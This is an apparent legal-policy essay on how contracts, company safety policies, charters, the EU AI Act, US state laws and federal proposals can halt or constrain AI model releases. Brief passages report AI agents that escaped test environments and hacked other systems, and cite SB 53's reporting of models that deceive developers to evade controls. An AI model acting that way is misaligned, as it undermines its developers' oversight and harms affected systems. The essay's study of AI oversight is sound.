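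An injunction would have been more useful if OpenAI had found out in time. Courts have long been willing to enforce promises not to do something. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, but a rival offered her more money. The court wouldn't make her sing for Lumley, but it forbade her to sing for the rival. A judge could likewise have forbidden Microsoft to start a training run above the cap. If the run had already finished, OpenAI would have needed an order against using the model, and Microsoft would have argued that damages would be enough.

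OpenAI could also have ended the contract if the breach was serious. That would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but Microsoft already held some older ones. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2020 message in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, an early language model, to use in its own products. Ending the licence can make further use of such a copy unlawful, but Microsoft would still have the copy until someone there deleted it.

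Companies that depend on each other may not want to go that far. According to The Decoder, Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was withholding technical information it owed Microsoft, and took the complaint to OpenAI's chief technology officer. The companies kept working together.

Contract law is much less useful against people who never agreed to the contract. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who downloaded that copy had not agreed to the licence. Meta sent takedown notices based on copyright, which Lemley and Henderson doubt it had.

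Someone outside the contract who deliberately causes a breach is easier to sue. Lumley also sued the rival theatre manager, and *Lumley v Gye* (1853) established that someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract can be liable. A company that bribed a Microsoft engineer to hand over OpenAI's weights would face that claim and probably a trade secret claim. Someone uninvolved in the bribe who later found the weights on a public website would be much harder to sue.

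A contract also can't bind parties who agree to change it. In November 2015, while planning OpenAI, Altman proposed to Musk that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts should refer to this rule. The Verge reports that Musk objected to the proposed structure, though not to this rule in particular. Under such a contract, the employer could stop a researcher from releasing a dangerous model. But if the employer wanted to release it, the researcher would not breach the contract by doing so, and an outsider could object only if some contract gave them that power.

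A contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from building AGI until 2030, but OpenAI lifted the ban in October 2025. A cloud services deal six months later seems to have removed the AGI clause, which was originally meant to prevent one company from controlling the technology.

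## Company policies and charters that promise limits

Several large developers have published policies that limit their own conduct. A developer can change such a policy without anyone's agreement, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause. If the developer breaks the policy, there may be nobody who can sue. Anthropic's policy is a good one to study because the company has kept every version since 2023 online.

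### How a safety policy works

A safety policy of this kind pairs capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, with safeguards. The developer tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to have the matching safeguards ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and tighter security around the weights.

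Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing each year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely. In an amended securities filing that November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

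### From holding back to weighing up

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

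Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

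Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that pass the AI research threshold. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. The first situation looks unlikely with OpenAI and Google so close, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second.

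In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it for admitting this openly. He is right about what the company gave up. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, but any developer can do that without a policy. Anthropic's argument about competitors still deserves to be taken seriously, since a pause that merely hands the lead to a reckless rival might make nobody safer.

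### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. None of the changes Anthropic has listed since affects this rule.

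Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto at this stage. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could remove a limit and exceed it the same day without breaking the policy.

Anthropic changed the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. The Trust can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

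Anthropic has also broken the policy in small ways. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The change may have been sensible, since Anthropic said that hurrying made the tests worse. But Anthropic had investigated its own breaches and then relaxed the rule, and no outsider had any right to object.

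Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, so breaking it voids nothing. It isn't even a breach in the legal sense unless a contract or some other law makes the promise binding. A large customer could insist on writing the policy into its contract, and California now requires big developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. (Anthropic deals with the California law in a separate document.)

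### When a broken promise is a deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices.

The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading people, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but once there is an order, each violation can cost up to $53,088, the same maximum as the daily penalty for merging without notice.

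In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

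The FTC would most easily win a case over a safety policy if the developer had lied about its current practices, for example by telling customers that a model had certain filters when it had switched them off. A broken promise about future conduct would be harder to challenge, because the company may have meant what it wrote and changed its mind later. Leaving the promise on its website after that could still mislead people. The FTC would also have to show that the policy mattered to customers, and a customer who uses the model for routine work such as spreadsheets may never have heard of ASL-3.

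Laws against deception give developers a reason to promise less. The FTC could have compared Anthropic's conduct with its old commitment not to train or deploy, which was definite. In the current version, Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments", so it would be difficult to persuade a judge that those goals had misled anyone. A company ordered to stop deceiving people could also comply by deleting the promise.

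### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities in the US. This gave Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California leverage when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change in return for written commitments.

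The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues.

The commitments also let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require precautions, up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee oversees model development too, but the wording on halting covers only release, so it might not apply to a model that OpenAI trains and uses internally.

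The committee's independence from the company was limited. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Kolter could attend that board's meetings only as an observer. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board.

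If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, the model would still work and customers' contracts would normally stand. But the Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, and the attorneys general could go to court over the broken commitments. They could ask a judge to order OpenAI to take a hosted model offline and, unlike a business suing for damages, wouldn't have to prove that they had lost money. Among the limits that developers have accepted so far, this one has the best chance of stopping a release, but it depends on a committee willing to halt a release and on elected officials willing to sue such a prominent company.

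### A stop in someone else's hands

Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that an evaluator can only look and warn. They propose a supervisor who can also block certain company actions, under a contract the company signs voluntarily.

The contract would list the actions the supervisor could stop: starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. A concern would go first to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor wouldn't report to the chief executive. All participating developers would pay into a shared fund that covers supervisors' fees, so no company could punish its supervisor by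 withholding payment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare supervising AI developers by agreement with the early supervision of American banks. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks had a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed the examination. Statutes came later. The analogy is encouraging up to a point, but a developer that left its supervisor might lose very little, whereas an expelled bank lost something it needed.

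Legally, the developer would be promising not to act after the supervisor says stop. A release after that would breach the contract but still take effect. Damages would be nearly useless because the supervisor would have lost no money. The contract should therefore provide for an injunction, like the one that kept Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theatre, and the supervisor would need enough notice of each release to get one.

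Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer facing a stop to years of work might also withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to a country that the contract doesn't reach. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud companies make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud companies matter most, because a developer's computing contract could let the provider suspend a training run whenever the supervisor ordered a stop. The developer's cooperation would then be unnecessary, at least on rented machines.

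They accept that the first company to sign would handicap itself, so they would have the stops take effect only when enough developers had joined. They also see the contract, which would bind companies willing to sign it, as a way to build up experience until there is a law.

### When a company lacks the power to act

A company could try to go further and make its own forbidden releases void. Courts once treated a company's contracts as void if they fell outside the purposes in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), an English company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even the shareholders' unanimous consent couldn't have saved it. This rule was hard on people who had dealt with a company in good faith, and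 companies learned to escape bad bargains by pointing to their charters.

Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated, no longer treats an act as invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it (General Corporation Law, section 124). But a shareholder can still ask a court to forbid the act beforehand, the corporation can claim its losses from the directors and officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorised business.

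If Alder, the fictional developer, were a Delaware corporation whose charter forbade releases without a safety committee's approval, an unapproved release would still be legally valid. But a shareholder could sue to prevent it, and almost anyone could become a shareholder once Alder's shares were on the stock market. Nobody can recall open weights, so the right to sue before their release would be far more useful than a declaration that the release was void. The charter would have to be specific, because a broad purpose such as developing AI for the benefit of humanity gives a judge very little basis for deciding whether a release violates it.

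Delaware treats limited liability companies (LLCs) differently. Their owners can arrange almost everything in a contract called the LLC agreement, and can specify in it that certain acts are void.

*CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018) was about a maker of metal credit cards. CompoSecure's LLC agreement required special approvals for several kinds of large contract and declared anything done without them "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The company signed a sales agreement that promised CardUX commissions, then refused to pay them, arguing that it had never obtained the approvals. The Delaware Supreme Court held that if the clause covered the sales agreement, the agreement was void and CompoSecure couldn't have made it valid by acting as if it were. The case then went back to the trial judge, who found that the clause didn't cover the sales agreement, because it hadn't committed CompoSecure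 to spending the necessary amount, so CompoSecure had to pay.

In *XRI v. Holifield* (2022), the clause did apply. Gregory Holifield, a co-founder of a company that handled water for oil producers, transferred his stake to another company as part of a loan deal. The LLC agreement made forbidden transfers void. The trial judge found that XRI had gone along with the transfer, which would normally have barred it from objecting. But he considered himself bound by *CompoSecure*, so he reluctantly held the transfer void and urged the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule. In 2023 the court declined, holding the parties to their choice of the word "void".

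Delaware's legislature softened this in 2021 by letting an LLC ratify a void act with the consent of the people whose approval the act originally needed, or of those who could amend the LLC agreement to permit it. Amendments in 2023 made clear that these people can consent by their conduct, including by acquiescing.

An LLC could write such a clause about AI models. Suppose Alder is an LLC whose agreement declares any release void unless the safety committee approves it. If Alder sells a copy of a model to Brook, the cloud company, without approval, the sale contract and the licence in it are probably void. Brook's copy and any published weights would still work, as they would if a statute voided the release.

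The clause would be unfair to Brook in one respect, because LLC agreements are usually private and Brook may never have seen it. But it could also be useful, because a buyer about to spend $300 million would want proof of the committee's approval before paying, so Brook's lawyers would check Alder's compliance without a regulator asking them to. The clause would be much less useful for sales to subscribers, who pay $20 a month and never ask to see an LLC agreement.

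The safety committee would need a veto over amendments as well as releases. Otherwise Alder's owners could ratify the forbidden release by themselves. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are corporations, so a clause of this kind would conflict with section 124.

### The pledges of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to alignment projects. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

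Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This wait applies to internal use, which rules on release alone don't cover.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these steps voluntary and unilateral and hopes "to formalize" them over time. He also sets out principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still the latest two days after his announcement, contains neither pledge.

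No outsider could have forced Anthropic to keep to the six-week delay, even if it had secretly started training in December. The FTC might then have treated the announcement as deceptive, and investors who relied on it might have had a claim under securities law. Inside the company, the board could have enforced the delay, and the Trust could have put pressure on the board through its power to elect directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

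Shareholders are in a weak position too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Once the company is listed, they will need to own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. But the directors have a great deal of discretion over that balance, and a court would be unlikely to find that it required a particular number of weeks.

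The same people could enforce the 14-day wait, but would find it harder to tell when Anthropic had broken it. The embedded evaluators might notice when researchers began to use a model, but Anthropic has announced nothing that would let them stop the work.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day. The Next Web reported that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limits changing over time. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

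Nobody could enforce the limits OpenAI proposed, because no developer had agreed to them. If developers signed an agreement, they could sue each other for breaking it, but an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can violate antitrust law, and courts won't enforce one that does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could choose a limit without rival developers' agreement and block the company from releasing any model above it.

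## What AI statutes and regulations do to a non-compliant model

A developer can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety policy. In AI statutes, legislators have written plenty about what is forbidden and who acts when a developer breaks the law, much less about what then happens to the model, and almost nothing about what happens to contracts about the model.

### The EU AI Act

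The EU AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but the developer takes on duties when it places the model on the EU market, that is, first supplies it there in the course of business. The supply can be free, so publishing the weights counts, as does selling hosted access. Article 53 generally requires the model's provider, usually its developer, to prepare technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

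These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) describes the powers it gained that day in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If these aren't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

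The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the article, the Commission can also demand an evaluation before a model is released in Europe. But the AI Act doesn't require a developer to delay the release until the evaluation is finished.

Article 93 matters most once a model is on the market. It lets the Commission "request" that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request therefore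 creates a duty, and ignoring it is a breach. But the request doesn't itself take the model off the market, and the original release remains legally effective.

The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching the underlying duties, withholding documents or refusing access. Article 101 sets a maximum of 3 per cent of turnover for all of these, although Christoph gives 1 per cent for withholding documents or refusing access. He estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For the invented developer in the earlier deterrence model, with its turnover of $6 billion, the maximum would be $180 million, far less than its $500 million gain. That developer would probably worry more about a withdrawal, which could end its European sales.

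Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" under the Act. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This could turn a pledge like Anthropic's 14-day wait into a duty that Anthropic couldn't drop on its own.

If the Commission tells Alder, the fictional developer, to withdraw its model, Alder can cut off hosted users in the EU within minutes and keep serving everyone else, because the Act covers only the EU market. Article 93 requests go to the provider, so Alder might need a contractual right to stop Brook, the cloud company with a private copy. Downloaded weights would stay out of reach, and Perez notes that no instrument he surveyed applies to sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face.

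The Act has no rule on whether customers' contracts stay valid after a breach or a withdrawal, so that depends on national law. The duties fall only on the provider, so under Germany's rule of thumb the contracts would probably stay valid. Customers who lost access could then claim refunds if their contracts allowed it.

### Can copyright owners enforce the Act in Germany?

German lawyers have debated whether private parties can sue over a breach of the AI Act. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, someone who breaches a law meant to protect particular individuals owes them damages. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* argues that this rule covers two of providers' duties under Article 53: respecting copyright owners' refusals to let others mine their work for data, and publishing the summary of training data.

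A photographer whose website refuses data mining has an argument for suing an AI developer that ignores her refusal. Copyright belongs to individuals, and the Act's preamble describes the training-data summary as a way to help people like her enforce their rights. The EU's highest court has been open to private lawsuits where they make EU law more effective, and they could do so here because the Commission can hardly check every refusal on the internet. In a case about Mercedes-Benz, the court looked for a direct link between the company and the person suing, and a developer arguably creates one by ignoring the photographer's refusal.

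The court has never set clear criteria, though, as the Wolters Kluwer analysis concedes. An opponent could also argue that Article 88 leaves no room for private claims, because it gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. That argument may fail because a claim for damages compensates a victim and doesn't supervise a developer, but no ruling has settled the question.

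Even if the photographer wins compensation and perhaps an order against further breaches, the model's release remains valid. The safety duties in Article 55 would be harder to enforce this way, because they protect the public and a claimant would have to show that they protect her in particular.

### Investigations into models nobody had released

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Limited staffing may be one reason. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

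By August 2026 the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber incidents involving their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in question. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Both readings have some support in the text. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no power over a dangerous model until its developer starts selling it or giving it away. Under either reading, a withdrawal request wouldn't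 help, because a developer can't withdraw a model it never put on the market.

A quick fine under the AI Act is unlikely. Christoph compares the Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of the Commission's early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. Fines are also politically difficult. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026.

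### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Brookings, the law relies on transparency and disclosure rather than restrictions on what a model can do.

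The developer writes its own framework, so it decides how much the law demands of it. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But breaking a rule while it is in the framework violates state law. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Alder's two million subscribers pay it in about 18 hours.

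SB 53 and New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, do nothing to a non-compliant model. Perez points out that the incidents developers must report under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. But neither law specifies what the recipient must do with the report or gives it any power to stop the model.

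New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature replaced it the following March with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with S.B. 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two laws.

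AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument against writing specific safety tests into a statute, but a weaker one against giving an official the power to stop a release, since the official could decide case by case.

None of the three laws provides that a breach makes a customer's contract void. The closest SB 53 comes is a ban on contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks.

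### The release bans that California and New York dropped

Legislators in both states had first tried to forbid dangerous releases outright. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

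SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. Perez notes that this covered the training run, the model itself and every derivative still in the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that hardly any other proposal addresses.

The bill used the word "void" for contract terms by which a developer tried to escape its liability under the bill or shift it to customers. California's legislators therefore knew how to make something void, but they did not do so for a forbidden release.

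Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, summarises his objection as being that the bill was too broad and took too little account of actual risk. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act forbade deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties went up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The version that takes effect in 2027 has no such ban, and its penalties go up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

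The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the general move from liability towards transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. The states mainly gave up the chance to go to court before a release, because a judge can't block a release that no law forbids.

### A Californian law that ends a model licence

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), in effect since August 2026, does affect contracts. It requires large providers of generative AI to build in a hidden label that identifies images, video and audio as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the label, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and public lawyers can sue to make it stop.

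The licence isn't void, since it was valid until the provider revoked it. But legislators here used the private contract to enforce the law, and they gave the user a separate duty to stop, so enforcement doesn't depend on the provider's willingness to sue. The same technique would help with Brook's private copy after a forbidden release. A statute could require Alder to end Brook's licence and require Brook to stop running the model, without cancelling Brook's promises to guard the weights.

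### What Washington has and hasn't done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory preclearance.

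The order therefore doesn't forbid any release or affect any contract. But its disclaimer only prevents officials from reading that section as a power to require approval, and doesn't remove powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the government used an export order to halt two Anthropic models.

In September, senators were negotiating a much stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain advanced models. Developers could challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors, and that the bill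 would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the reports don't describe any rule on contracts. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Trump has suggested that existing powers are enough, so he might veto a bill.

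Members of the House of Representatives have introduced two bills that would create emergency powers over AI developers, but neither has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require large developers to maintain the means to shut their models down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after a serious incident. The penalty for defying such an order could reach $20 million a day, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. At that rate, penalties would cancel out the $500 million gain in the deterrence model in 25 days. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers over frontier developers and allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

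| Instrument | What it forbids | Who acts | What happens to the model | What happens to contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying a model without meeting the duties on documents, testing and risk | European Commission | Stays available unless the provider complies with a request to restrict, withdraw or recall it | No rule; national law decides |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from 2027); Illinois S.B. 315 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report incidents | State authorities | Nothing | No rule that voids them |
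| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | State attorney general | A judge could have ordered the developer to stop | Void only where they shifted liability |
| California SB 942 | Disabling the label on AI-generated content | The provider, then public lawyers | The company that disabled it has to stop using the system | The provider has to revoke that company's licence |
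| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Releasing a model that the government has blocked | Federal government, subject to the courts | Stays unreleased if the developer obeys | None reported |

### The case for approval before release

Under most of these laws, officials act after a release, which may be too late for open weights. If a developer needs approval first, officials decide while the developer still holds every copy. The developer also has to produce the evidence, which is sensible because it knows the most about the model. A cloud company could easily check whether a model had approval.

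Some developers accept part of this. When Anthropic protested the export order in June 2026, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair, transparent and set out in a statute.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The check would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish testing on time, and could be weaker in practice than on paper. The think tank suggested that the government do the testing itself rather than wait for a private industry of assessors to grow, which seems practical when there are only about five frontier developers.

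EU merger control also clears a deal if officials miss the deadline, but there officials can block the deal before the deadline. Approval by default protects companies from a slow agency, but it also gives them a reason to want the agency to stay slow.

Requiring approval before release also has drawbacks. Officials can hold back useful models, including some that would help defend against attacks, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. The requirement also doesn't cover internal use unless the law addresses that separately. On balance, the case for approval looks strong for open weights, because nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are out. It is weaker for hosted models, because a power to suspend access quickly would give much of the same protection.

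### The First Amendment objection

In the United States, a requirement to get approval might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something before anyone has ruled it unlawful. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify limits on releasing open models or offering API access as prior restraints imposed by officials.

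Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on whether model weights are speech. Courts have treated source code as protected speech because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher also think the weights are probably unprotected, though they would protect the algorithms.

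Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point about outputs. ChatGPT may tell a user that Paul is the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so it's hard to say whose opinion the law would suppress. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a good claim to count as "pure speech". A law aimed at them would then have to serve a compelling interest by narrow means.

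Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, since people don't read billions of numbers to find out what an engineer thinks. But a ban on hosted access also stops people from getting text they want to read, and a court could well find that this burdens their rights even if the weights aren't speech.

A dispute over encryption shows what a court might object to in a rule that requires approval before publication. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed government approval to publish encryption code online, because American export rules treated publication as an export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and Bernstein couldn't get a proper review in court. The court later withdrew the ruling so that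 more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

Vagle (2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*) thinks it's unclear whether weights are speech, but concludes that any approval system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice, because the protections would make the system fairer even if the courts decided they weren't necessary.

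The classic list of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a rule that cinemas could show only films a state board had approved. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly and, if it wants to ban a film, must itself go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. Other cases require narrow and definite criteria, so that officials can't refuse something because they dislike it.

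For an AI model, the *Freedman* procedure might give an agency 30 days to test it against published criteria. To block the release for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge, who would have a short deadline to rule. The Senate draft, as reported, would instead make the developer go to court. That might still be constitutional. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court didn't require the *Freedman* procedure for park permits, because the city issued them without regard to what anyone planned to say. An AI agency that tested only what a model can do would claim the same neutrality. But when the dangerous ability is explaining how to grow a virus, what a model can do is hard to separate from what it says.

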